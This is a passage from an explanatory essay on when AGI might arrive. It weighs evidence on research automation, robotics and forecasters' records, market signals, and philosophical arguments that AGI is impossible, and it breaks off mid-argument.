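AI companies have not automated most of their own work, which suggests that organisations are not the only obstacle. Reluctance isn't the problem at OpenAI, where the median researcher used AI worth $2,400 a day at list prices in October 2026. Yet OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents succeeded on their own in only 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, twice the figure for March. They succeeded 79 per cent of the time when monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent when writing code for the systems that run OpenAI's models.

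In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues from such data that METR's time horizons greatly exaggerate the length of real research tasks that AI can complete. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring. That difference is Naam's main point, and it is a good reason not to read the horizons as forecasts of when AI will take over jobs. The Center for AI Safety's results on the Remote Labor Index also support him. Models did no worse on projects that took people longer, so a single time horizon can't describe what they can do.

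Incomplete automation can still have large effects. METR later investigated Anthropic from the inside and estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. According to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR thinks AI's contribution to research probably explains most of the speedup. METR's findings are stronger evidence of acceleration than anything available in September. They also suggest that other organisations could get more from current systems, though few have as much work that can be checked or staff who build the tools.

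### Driving, hands and the physical world

Even an AI that did remote work perfectly could not fully do most jobs. The economists Jonathan Dingel and Brent Neiman estimated in 2020 that people could do only 37 per cent of American jobs entirely from home. One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* observes that using a computer is just one task among many in most jobs.

In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was fairly easy to make computers play draughts or pass intelligence tests like an adult, but very hard to give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. This observation is now called Moravec's paradox. He explained it by evolution, since natural selection has refined seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, but abstract reasoning only recently. We find walking across a cluttered room easier than algebra because evolution has equipped us very well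 for walking and hardly at all for algebra. This plausibly explains why robots lag behind chatbots, but not how long they will continue to.

LeCun makes a similar argument when he compares machines with a 17-year-old who learns to drive in about 20 hours. The teenager has already learned, over roughly 90,000 waking hours, how objects move and what a child chasing a ball is likely to do, so the lessons need only add the controls and the rules of the road. Twenty hours is therefore a misleading measure of how fast people learn, but LeCun can accept this because he thinks machines lack this background knowledge.

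Machines can drive, however. By September 2025 the taxis of Waymo, Google's sister company, had covered 127 million miles with nobody at the wheel. By the company's own analysis, they had about 90 per cent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had. In February 2026 Waymo reported more than 400,000 rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. A learner who drives for 20 hours at 30 miles an hour covers 600 miles, so the fleet had driven over 200,000 times as far, not counting practice in simulation. The taxis therefore support LeCun's claim that machines learn inefficiently, but they are also evidence that inefficient learners can do the job.

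Waymo's history also fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account. The project began at Google in 2009, opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020, and was still adding cities one at a time years later. The cars still struggle with unusual events. When a power cut put out traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025, many of the cars asked remote staff for confirmation before proceeding, the requests piled up, and stationary taxis blocked the streets.

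Manual work may be harder to automate than driving. Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba, argued in *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (2025) that robots won't learn to use their hands by watching videos of people. A video doesn't record what the fingers feel, and a human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors. Brooks describes an experiment in which a woman took about four times as long to light a match after researchers numbed her fingertips. He argues that speech recognition and computer vision succeeded because engineers already knew how to record sound and images, and that nobody has a comparable way to record touch.

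Robots have improved since he wrote this. Anthropic says that Claude Fable 5.2 can control robots in tasks it was never explicitly trained for, such as unscrewing a bottle cap. Its announcement, quoted in thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, says the model beat most systems built specifically to control robots on a test with a simulated two-armed robot. This is notable for a general-purpose model, but the robot is simulated and the model sees it only through camera images, so the result provides little evidence about its ability to use touch.

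Whether any of this counts against AGI depends on the definition, and many definitions leave out physical skill, with good reason. A person who loses the use of their hands is no less intelligent, and a robot may fail because of poor fingers rather than poor software. Researchers can test the fingers by having a person control the robot. A Stanford team did this in 2024 with a two-armed robot called Mobile ALOHA. The operators stood behind it, watched with their own eyes and used it to cook and do laundry, although they couldn't feel what its grippers touched. So, for chores like these at least, a robot doesn't need better hands.

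## What do forecasts say, and how have sceptics' predictions fared?

Forecasters' dates for AGI range from 2027 to the next century, partly because they disagree about AI and partly because they are forecasting different events under different conditions.

The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, a small group best known for *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 10 November 2026) forecasts two milestones. The first is a "superhuman AI researcher", AI so capable that a company would rather use it with no human researchers than employ the world's best researchers with no AI. The second is AI that can automate all white-collar work.

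Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, had long given AGI a 50 per cent chance of arriving by 2028. Inc. Russia reported, without quoting him, that he raised this to 65 per cent around the time of the Riemann proof.

Larger groups give later dates for artificial general intelligence. Metaculus is a website where anyone can enter a forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) questions a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an unusually good record of predicting world events. AI Impacts, a research group, surveys people who have published at leading AI conferences.

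| Source | Date | Respondents | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Nov 2026 | Six authors | Superhuman AI researcher, if nobody deliberately slows AI down | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | Nov 2026 | Six authors | AI that can automate all white-collar work, on the same condition | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Legg, reported by Inc. Russia | Nov 2026 | One person | AGI ("minimal AGI" in his earlier forecasts) | 65% by 2028 |
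| Metaculus | July 2026 | About 1,800 | "Weakly general" AI | August 2028 |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | About 1,900 | First general AI system | October 2032 |
| FRI | April–May 2026 | Experts and superforecasters | AI better than 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical job, if it arrives before 2100 | Median 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) |
| AI Impacts | 2023 | 2,778 researchers | Machines do every task better and more cheaply than people | Median 2047 |
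| AI Impacts | 2023 | The same survey | Machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply | Median 2116 |

### How much do definitions explain?

Legg's forecast sounds bolder without his definition of AGI. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* describes minimal AGI as AI that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. Full AGI, which could also develop new scientific theories or compose symphonies, would follow three to six years later. So he could expect minimal AGI in 2028 and still agree with someone who expects full AGI in 2033. In September 2026 he said it was premature to declare AGI achieved, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*.

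Different criteria also explain the four-year gap between the two Metaculus dates. The earlier date requires a single system that can, among other things, pass a form of Turing test, do well on a school maths exam and learn an old video game. The later date also requires a robot that can assemble a model car from its instructions.

FRI's panel gave an 80 per cent chance that most of its members will agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. Its median date of 2050 assumes that they will. The panel's answers therefore imply roughly a 40 per cent chance (half of 80) of such agreement by 2050, and the median without that assumption would be later.

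Definitions can't explain the 69 years between the two AI Impacts dates. Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap to economic deployment, which they say full automation requires, but the survey's instructions were to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they can also do every job, since jobs consist of tasks. The respondents' answers were therefore inconsistent, and a person's date for AGI may depend a good deal on how the question is asked. Even with one definition, changes in wording move the answers by 10 to 15 years. The median date for machines doing every task was also 13 years earlier than in the previous survey, conducted one year before.

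A much-quoted survey, reported in 2025 by a panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), found that 76 per cent of 475 respondents thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This is good evidence that LeCun's doubts about the present method are common among researchers. But the survey gives no date for AGI, and a person could expect scaling to fail and a new method to produce AGI within ten years. Most respondents answered before researchers had seen much of what reasoning models can do.

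Forecasts from company leaders need extra caution. Demis Hassabis said in December 2025 that AGI was five to ten years away, and in October 2026 that it would come in 2028 or 2029. The Tom's Guide article *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* notes that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments and economists take the subject more seriously.

### Did the AI 2027 group change its mind?

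In January 2026 newspapers reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, had pushed his forecast for superintelligence back to 2034. Many readers took this as an admission that the scenario had failed. According to Longterm Wiki, which summarises his group's correction, *The Guardian*, *The Washington Post* and *The Independent* had compared the year he previously thought most likely with his new median.

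The most likely year for AGI to arrive and the median forecast can be far apart. Suppose that someone gives AGI a 20 per cent chance of arriving in 2027, 15 per cent in 2028, 10 per cent in 2029, 5 per cent in 2030 and 50 per cent later or never. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is the end of 2030. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that 2027 was Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing. His median had moved later by publication, but the whole team still thought 2027 was one of the most likely years.

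AI Futures Project lengthened its forecasts in 2025, though by less than the headlines suggested. Its *AI Futures Model*, published in December 2025, put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the model behind *AI 2027* had. Kokotajlo's own median for this milestone was then late 2029, but by April 2026 it had moved to mid-2028 (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

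Part of that change was a matter of judgement. Kokotajlo had assumed that AI would need to complete three-year tasks 80 per cent of the time before it could replace a company's programmers. Claude Opus 4.6 impressed him so much that he lowered this to one year. Going from one year to three takes log₂(3), or about 1.6, doublings of the time horizon, so at his estimate of four months per doubling, this decision alone brought the date forward by about six months. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) called the method's weaknesses "huge", since nobody knows what time horizon would be enough, or whether any would.

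The November forecast was a much bigger change, moving Lifland's median for the superhuman researcher from about 2030 to 2027. According to a reader's comment on the AI Futures Project site, Kokotajlo's August estimate of the chance that all white-collar work would be automated by the end of 2027 was 23 per cent, below the group's entire new range. The main reason for the change was METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI itself accounts for a 1.7-fold acceleration. Even in their most aggressive model, the chance of that by November had been less than 4 per cent. The December model had forecast slower progress largely because it assumed that AI would speed up research less before coding was fully automated, and METR's estimate suggests that this assumption was wrong.

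The group then projected the new data in several ways, which gave dates between February 2027 and mid-2028. Several of these methods rely on the same few months of data from one company, which makes their agreement less impressive. METR's estimate is also very uncertain, and outsiders can't check all of its reasoning because, according to thezvi, the published version leaves out some key findings. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, an issue of the same newsletter, Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 per cent and worries that some people are overreacting. Naam goes further, saying that the length of real research tasks OpenAI's systems complete 80 per cent of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than *AI 2027* predicted.

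A forecast that moves by three years in three months could easily move again. The group assumes in its forecasts that companies won't slow down, though it urges them to. If they do, a later date won't show that the group was wrong.

### What do the optimists' failures prove?

Sceptics often point out that people have been predicting AGI for a long time. Two founders of AI made early predictions that turned out to be badly wrong. Herbert Simon wrote in 1965 that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, and Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that most of the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be solved within a generation.

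Geoffrey Hinton, who later won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they could within five years, or perhaps ten. Hospitals still employ radiologists, and in 2025 the Mayo Clinic had 55 per cent more of them than in 2016. Hinton has since said that he was wrong about the timing and was thinking only of image analysis. Radiologists also talk to patients, advise other doctors and carry out procedures.

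These failures are a good reason to distrust confident predictions of a date, particularly from people who work on the technology. They are much weaker evidence about when AGI will arrive, because Simon's prediction for 1985 would have been wrong whether the true date was 2030 or 2300.

One way to turn the record into a probability is Laplace's rule of succession, which assumes that each year has the same unknown chance of success. After n years without AGI, the chance that it arrives in the next m years is

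P = m / (n + m + 1)

Researchers founded the field at a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, so n is 70. For the six years to the end of 2032, the rule gives 6/77, or about 8 per cent. This estimate is crude because it ignores everything known about AI, including all the progress since 1956. Still, seventy years of failure, taken alone, would leave AGI by 2032 unlikely but not absurd.

The list of failed forecasts is also selective. In 2011, when few researchers took AGI seriously, Legg first published his forecast of a 50 per cent chance of AGI by 2028, and he was still defending it in 2023, according to IT之家's *谷歌 DeepMind 联合创始人：到 2028 年人类有 50% 的可能实现 AGI*. His forecast has held up far better than Simon's so far, though he may yet be wrong, and a single outcome can't refute a 50 per cent forecast.

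A clearer test is coming soon. In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected AI to match Nobel Prize winners in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gave powerful AI about a 6 per cent chance of arriving by then. Its author, Ryan Greenblatt, will probably be right about the date, but he was too cautious about the pace. According to thezvi, he had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year.

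### Have the sceptics done better?

The best-known early sceptic is the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who thought that human skill depends on having a body and living among other people. In a 1965 report he mocked the chess programs of the day, one of which had lost to a ten-year-old. Two years later he lost to Mac Hack, a program written at MIT. He replied, fairly, that he had only described what existing programs could do. But he had also doubted that computers could play very well without a human sense of which moves matter, and in 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion by examining about 200 million positions a second. Dreyfus was right that the researchers were too optimistic and that people don't play chess by searching like this, but he wrongly assumed that a machine would have to play as people do.

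Gary Marcus published *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022. As a forecast of slowing progress, the title was badly wrong about the next four years. ChatGPT came out eight months later, and GPT-4 four months after that. Marcus says he was writing about particular faults, such as unreliability and invented facts, and those persist, though they are less common. He also recommended combining neural networks with systems that follow explicit rules. The Riemann proof came from a language model working with a proof checker, which is arguably a combination of that kind, so he deserves some credit for the recommendation.

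Rodney Brooks's predictions are much easier to judge. On 1 January 2018 he published a list of dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, and he has marked them in public every New Year since. For many, he gave a year before which the event would not happen. He was right that carmakers would not deliver the driverless cars they had promised for about 2020, and he says that his dates have more often been too early than too late. But he also predicted that no large American city would have driverless taxis able to pick up and drop off anywhere, even within a limited area, before 2032. Waymo's passengers in San Francisco can already choose most addresses in its service area, so he seems to have been too pessimistic there, although remote staff still help the cars when they get stuck.

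Marcus also has a bet with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI. They agreed on ten tasks in December 2024, and Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of them by the end of 2027, as judged by a panel. If Brundage wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to charity. If Brundage loses, he gives $20,000. At those stakes, Brundage needs a 91 per cent (10/11) chance of winning to break even.

The tasks include following the plot of a new film, writing legal briefs without inventing cases, learning almost any new video game within hours, and turning ordinary mathematical proofs into a form that software can check. Recent systems have come close to doing some of these. But three of the ten tasks are to produce Pulitzer-worthy books, Oscar-worthy screenplays and Nobel-worthy scientific discoveries, all with little or no human help. Brundage can fail at only two tasks, so he needs at least one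 of these three. The Riemann proof probably wouldn't count, because Alpöge guided Claude for months. Literary success doesn't look close either, since Zvi wrote in *AI #196* in late November that AI remains "remarkably bad" at writing. Marcus is therefore still the favourite, with thirteen months to go.

Forecasts of test scores provide a larger sample. In a 2022 tournament, FRI asked how likely AI was to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The superforecasters said 2.3 per cent and the AI experts 8.6 per cent. In July 2025, two companies' models reached the gold-medal standard. In 2026 FRI said recent benchmark results suggest that the median expert on its current panel is substantially underestimating progress. The panel's date of 2050 therefore looks late, but how late depends on how closely benchmarks track general intelligence.

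Other forecasters overestimated benchmark progress in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, though its author doesn't think they should change their views much as a result. Those who expected human-level AI before 2030 also tended to predict higher scores, but two people can predict the same scores and still disagree about AGI. Epoch gives the example of Lifland and the founders of Mechanize, including Erdil. Their timelines differ largely because they disagree about how much benchmarks matter. A sceptic like Erdil could therefore predict benchmark scores correctly and still be wrong about AGI, or the reverse.

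### Could anyone be 99.9 per cent sure?

An essay from November 2025 puts the chance of AGI arriving before the end of 2032 at less than 1 in 1,000, and says the writer's real estimate may be below 1 in 10,000. It argues mainly that current systems learn thousands of times more slowly than people and that more computing power can't make up the difference. The writer later compared the odds with those of an independent candidate winning an American presidential election.

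The argument about slow learning is serious, but it can't justify a number this small unless the writer is almost certain that it is sound. A 5 per cent chance that it contains a mistake, combined with a 10 per cent chance of AGI by 2032 if it does, would give 0.5 per cent, five times the essay's upper limit. A 5 per cent chance of error is generous to the essay, because the mathematical results of 2026 have already undermined its claim that language models produce no new ideas. In an earlier post, the writer cited scores near zero on ARC-AGI-2 as a sign of slow progress, but the best score passed 80 per cent within a year.

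The surveys don't help the essay's case either, because a late median is compatible with a fair chance of an early date. The essay mentions that experts and superforecasters put AGI after 2045, which makes its view look less unusual. However, researchers in the AI Impacts survey gave not only a median of 2047 but also a 10 per cent chance by 2027.

It would be very hard for a forecaster to justify this much confidence with a good record. If a forecaster says "1 in 1,000" about n events and none of them happens, we can be 95 per cent confident only that the true rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is as low as 1 in 1,000 would therefore take about 3,000 such predictions, with none of the events happening. People are this confident that perpetual motion machines are impossible because well-tested physics rules them out. A proof that computers can't have general intelligence would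 also justify such confidence. An argument about what current methods do badly could reasonably lower the probability to a few per cent, or further if AGI has to learn as efficiently as people do.

### Do markets expect AGI?

Some sceptics would rather trust investors, who lose money when they are wrong. In 2023 the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argued that financial markets were not expecting transformative AI, meaning AI that causes either explosive growth or human extinction, within the next few decades. They looked at real interest rates, which are interest rates after inflation. In a standard economic model,

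r = ρ + θg

Here r is the real interest rate and g is the growth of consumption per person. The term ρ measures how much people prefer to consume now, partly because they may not be alive later, and θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If ρ is 1 per cent, θ is 1 and consumption grows by 2 per cent a year, the interest rate is 3 per cent. If people expect growth of 30 per cent, it is 31 per cent, because people who expect to be rich soon won't save at a low interest rate. Expecting extinction also raises the interest rate, by raising ρ, since there is little point in saving for a future that may not come. In early 2023, thirty-year inflation-protected American bonds paid only about 1.5 per cent.

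Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi later looked at how bond yields moved around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. On average, long-term yields fell and stayed lower for weeks. If investors had taken each new model as a sign that explosive growth was coming, yields should have risen.

But both results concern transformative AI, and AGI might not be transformative. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right about slow adoption, AGI could arrive in 2030 and raise growth by only a percentage point or two over the next decade, which would hardly affect bond prices. Interest rates also depend on government borrowing, central banks and how much people save for retirement, so a small effect would be hard to detect.

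Markets may also be wrong. An investor who expects AGI in 2035 can bet on higher interest rates, but may have to hold the position at a loss for years until others agree. Someone who expects extinction has even less reason to bet, because they would not be alive to use the winnings. Most bond traders also have no special knowledge of AI, and the FRI results suggest that even experts underestimate how fast AI improves.

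Investors in AI companies seem far more optimistic than bondholders. Sarma and colleagues count capital investment among the more informative signals about AGI, because it comes from informed people risking their own money. But that investment could pay off if AI became a very profitable tool without ever becoming AGI, so it is weak evidence that the companies' shareholders expect AGI.

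## Can AGI be proved impossible?

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no computer program can work out, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop or run for ever. This doesn't rule out AGI, because as far as anyone knows people can't do it either. To prove that AGI is impossible, someone has to find an ability that people have and show that no computer could have it, or that none could acquire it in a reasonable time. Philosophers and scientists have tried to do this with a theorem in logic, the theory of complex systems and the mathematics of learning.

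### Can people see truths that machines cannot prove?

The theorem in logic is about formal systems. A formal system consists of axioms and of rules for deriving theorems from them, all so exact that a computer could check every step. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its opposite. In 1931 Kurt Gödel showed how to construct, for any consistent system F that is strong enough for arithmetic, a statement about numbers that amounts to

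G(F) = "F does not prove this statement"

If F proved G(F), it could also prove that such a proof exists, which is the negation of G(F), so F would be inconsistent. Therefore, if F is consistent, it does not prove G(F), which is what G(F) states, so G(F) is true.

The Oxford philosopher Lucas (1961), in *Minds, machines and Gödel*, concluded that minds are essentially different from machines. His argument has four steps:

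1. Every machine is a physical version of some formal system F, so it can establish only the theorems of F.
2. If F is consistent and includes arithmetic, it cannot prove G(F), which is true.
3. A person can see that G(F) is true.
4. So no machine can do everything that a mind can do.

Most critics reject the claim that a person can see that G(F) is true. Gödel's reasoning establishes only that *if* F is consistent, G(F) is true. Hilary Putnam pointed out in 1960, in reply to an earlier version of the argument, that the machine can prove this too. To conclude that G(F) is true, a person must know that F is consistent. That may be easy for a textbook system of arithmetic, but nobody could tell by inspection whether a system as complicated as a human mind is consistent. Experts have been wrong about much simpler systems. Gottlob Frege spent years developing a few axioms from which he hoped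 to derive arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell told him that they led to a contradiction.

In 1967 Paul Benacerraf drew a weaker conclusion from Gödel's theorem, that perhaps each of us is a machine but can't find out which one. In that case, someone who found a description of their own program couldn't prove it was consistent, so they couldn't use Lucas's method to show that it wasn't theirs.

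People have similar blind spots. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley offered the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". If Lucas asserts it, he contradicts himself. Everyone else can see that it is true, but nobody would conclude from this that Lucas is less intelligent than they are.

The argument does work against a machine that we have good reason to trust. Suppose a machine asserts only what the proof checker Lean accepts. Mathematicians who are confident that Lean's axioms are consistent can see that the Gödel statement for those axioms is true, and the machine can't prove it. But if its programmers add the consistency of those axioms as a new axiom, the machine can prove the statement too. The enlarged system has its own Gödel statement, which the machine can prove only after another addition, and so on. Lucas thought a person could always go one step further. A program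 can also add such axioms one after another, and there is no evidence that people can continue beyond the point where every program has to stop.

The physicist Roger Penrose revived the argument in two books, and in the second, *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), he tried to avoid having to examine F at all. Reducing Suffering's *Replies to the Lucas-Penrose Argument* quotes a summary of this version, which goes roughly as follows:

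1. Suppose that a formal system F captures all my reasoning.
2. I know that my reasoning is sound, meaning that it proves only truths. So F is sound, and so is F′, which is F plus the assumption that I am F.
3. I therefore know that G(F′) is true.
4. But F′ cannot prove G(F′), although I have just established it with nothing more than my own reasoning and that assumption.
5. This is a contradiction, so no formal system captures my reasoning.

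The weak point in Penrose's argument is the claim to know that one's own reasoning is sound. Mathematicians can miss mistakes for years. Alfred Kempe's proof that four colours are enough for any map stood for eleven years before anyone found the error. Turing and the logician Solomon Feferman both doubted arguments that treat people as infallible. *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition* (2019), which offers a theorem about agents that can make mistakes, agrees with them that earlier theorems did not avoid this assumption. Gödel also proved that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. If we were such systems, we could not prove our own soundness, so Penrose can't simply take it as known.

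Krajewski (2020), in *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments Based on Gödel's Theorem*, goes further and proves general theorems which imply that Lucas's own arithmetic would be inconsistent. No mechanical test separates all the consistent systems from the inconsistent ones, so if Lucas asserted G(F) for every machine he met, he would be wrong whenever the machine was inconsistent. Gödel did not think that his theorems alone ruled out a mechanical mind. In a 1951 lecture, he concluded that either the mind surpasses every machine or there are mathematical problems that no human could ever solve.

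Rucker (2020), in *A Note on the Lucas Argument*, calls the argument "a thoroughly dead horse", but separates it from the speculation by Penrose and Stuart Hameroff that the brain works as a quantum computer. That idea could be right even though the argument from Gödel fails. But a quantum computer would not be enough for Penrose, because an ordinary computer can in principle compute everything a quantum computer can, only more slowly. Penrose needs new physics that no computer can simulate, and nobody has found any. If somebody did, engineers might be able to build machines that used it too.

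The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel's Theorem* notes that, if Lucas is right, no machine could have the same cognitive abilities as a human. But AGI only has to match people across most intellectual tasks, and hardly any jobs require recognising the Gödel statements of complicated machines.

### Is the mind too complex to model?

Landgrebe and Smith's argument concerns the whole of human intelligence, so it would rule out far more than one unusual mathematical ability. They first made it at length in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022). William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at the University at Buffalo, where Smith also works, analysed the book's reasoning step by step. As Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, reconstructs it, the argument comes to this:

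1. The human brain is a complex system.
2. The only way to build a machine with human-level intelligence is to emulate the human "neurocognitive system" in software.
3. An emulation needs a mathematical model that predicts the system's behaviour.
4. Nobody can produce such a model of a complex system.
5. So AGI is impossible.

Rapaport rejects both the need to emulate the brain and the claim that no adequate model is possible.

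A complex system, in the sense used here, exchanges energy with its surroundings, its parts keep influencing one another, its behaviour depends on context, and it can enter kinds of state that did not exist before. Landgrebe and Smith often use conversation as an example, since any remark can change what the speakers are trying to do. A clock may have hundreds of parts, but it is complicated rather than complex, because a few equations describe how it will behave.

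In their paper of October 2026, Landgrebe and Smith base the claim about models on the concept of ergodicity. A process is ergodic with respect to a quantity X if the average of X over one very long history equals its average over all possible histories:

lim (T→∞) (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ X(t) dt = E[X]

They illustrate a non-ergodic process with a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters. Each round multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. Across a large crowd of players, average wealth grows by 5 per cent a round, because ½ × 1.5 + ½ × 0.6 = 1.05. But a typical player wins about as often as they lose, and one win and one loss multiply their wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9. That is a factor of √0.9, or about 0.949, for each round, so the typical player loses about 5 per cent a round. If everyone starts with $100, the typical player has 52 cents after 100 rounds, while a few enormous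 winners raise the average to about $13,000.

Landgrebe and Smith think machine learning cannot model non-ergodic processes either. Training reduces a model's average error on past examples, but that average is a reliable guide to future errors only if past and future examples come from the same distribution, so that the same kinds of situation turn up about equally often. They argue that people and their surroundings keep producing situations for which the past is no guide, so no sample of human behaviour could be adequate.

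The gamble doesn't show this. A player's wealth is non-ergodic, but the rules that govern it are very easy to learn. Someone who watched 400 rounds would have seen both multipliers and could estimate their probabilities to within about five percentage points. From that they could work out both the crowd's average and the typical player's decline. Rules that kept changing would be harder to learn, but that is a different property from non-ergodicity. Landgrebe and Smith concede that the example does not generalise to real complex systems, which they think lack its regularity. Human life contains many surprises, but much of it also recurs, including grammar, the effects of gravity and the filing of tax returns. Their case therefore depends on how irregular human life is, which the mathematics of ergodicity can't settle.

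Their mathematics also supports a weaker conclusion than the one they draw. When the future differs from the past, a low error in training no longer guarantees a low error in use, but the error in use can still be low. City traffic is full of new situations, and the book, as Rapaport quotes it, argues that self-driving cars need the reliability of a mathematical proof and can't have it. Waymo's taxis have no such proof, but by the company's own analysis they have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers, who have no such proof either.

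### Are brains computable because physics is?

Landgrebe and Smith are more convincing when they answer two popular arguments that AGI must be possible. One relies on the universal approximation theorem, which George Cybenko and, separately, Kurt Hornik and colleagues proved in 1989. A neural network with a single layer of units between input and output can approximate any continuous function to any accuracy, provided the inputs stay within a bounded range and the layer is large enough. If intelligent behaviour is a function from inputs to outputs, some network must come close to it.

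Landgrebe and Smith reply that the theorem proves only that suitable weights exist, not that training will find them. The theorem also applies to a fixed function on a fixed range of inputs, but they think the situations people face have no fixed range and there may be no stable function to approximate. The point about training is correct and is enough to answer this argument for AGI. It doesn't show that AGI is impossible, because it leaves open whether training can find suitable weights.

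The other argument starts from physics. In 1985 David Deutsch proposed that a universal quantum computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system, an idea now known as the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle. The brain is a finite physical system, so a computer could simulate it, and the simulation would presumably be as intelligent as the original.

Landgrebe and Smith accept that the mind is entirely physical, but they raise three objections. First, they say the principle is a conjecture. Second, they argue that a simulation would need the equations that govern the brain and the exact starting state of about 10²⁶ particles, along with everything in the environment that affects them, and that nobody could measure all that. Third, they argue that even a perfect simulation of one brain would not predict an open environment.

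The second objection is a good reason to think that nobody will build AGI by copying a brain particle by particle. The third is much weaker. A simulation could do an engineer's job if it responded to events exactly as that engineer would, even though neither could predict everything in their environment.

### Must a machine copy the whole organism?

The remaining claim is that human-level intelligence requires emulating the human system. Landgrebe and Smith argue for this by noting that drugs and neurological diseases can damage a person's thinking even when they affect only part of the brain. This shows that a human brain depends on its parts, but not that every intelligent system needs the same parts. For example, a petrol car won't run with a broken fuel pump, but an electric car doesn't need one.

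Rapaport distinguishes emulation, which goes through the same steps as the original, from simulation, which only has to produce the same results. Pocket calculators, for example, add in binary but give the same answers as people. He also asks whose brain a machine would have to emulate, since people differ. In his view, AGI only needs to perform somewhere within the human range, mistakes included. He compares the argument to saying that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough.

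Rapaport also doubts that an adequate model is impossible. "Cannot" might mean that nobody currently knows how to model complex systems, or that no future mathematics could do it. Landgrebe and Smith need the second meaning, but Rapaport thinks their evidence supports only the first. Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, by showing that such a program would lead to a contradiction. Landgrebe and Smith have no proof of this kind. Their book supports the claim that no mathematical revolution will help partly by appealing to the authority of Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg. Engineers have also built many things they could not fully model, such as steam engines, which ran for decades before anyone had a good theory of heat.

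Another problem is that the same reasoning seems to rule out human learning. People also learn from a limited past and must act in a changing world. Landgrebe and Smith accept that the brain copes, and they define intelligence as the ability to respond adequately to new situations without preparation. If the brain does this using patterns that carry over from the past, a machine might learn those patterns too. If the brain uses some other method, Landgrebe and Smith need to explain why no machine could use it.

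Landgrebe and Smith could answer that a computer can only run a mathematical model, whereas a brain doesn't need one. Nobody designed the brain, so nobody had to understand it first. But developers don't write down the equations of intelligence before training a neural network either. They adjust the network until it works, and they don't understand much of what it does. Landgrebe and Smith count the result as an implicit model fitted to old data. Yet evolution also fitted the brain to old conditions, through the survival of our ancestors, and the brain can still deal with new ones. To treat brains and neural networks differently, Landgrebe and Smith would need to show that living things differ from machines in some deeper way, as the biologist Robert Rosen tried to do with a proof about organisms.

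They also predict that models will fail on token sequences that are not in their training data. Taken literally, this is already false. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ possible sequences of 20 tokens, so almost every long question is new, and models answer many of them correctly. If they mean new kinds of problems, the prediction is more reasonable but harder to test, though the Riemann proof is some evidence against it.

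### Is human behaviour too hard to learn?

A computer might be able to think like a person even if nobody could ever train one to do so. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) assume that human thinking is a form of computation, so a suitable program exists in principle. They claim to have proved that finding it by learning from data is intractable, meaning that the work required grows so fast with the size of the problem that no computer could solve large cases. For a problem of size n = 100, a method that takes n³ steps needs a million, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰.

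They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who can draw examples of human behaviour from a distribution D. Each example pairs a situation s with something that a person might do in it. The engineer has to find a program A, no longer than a given limit, that satisfies

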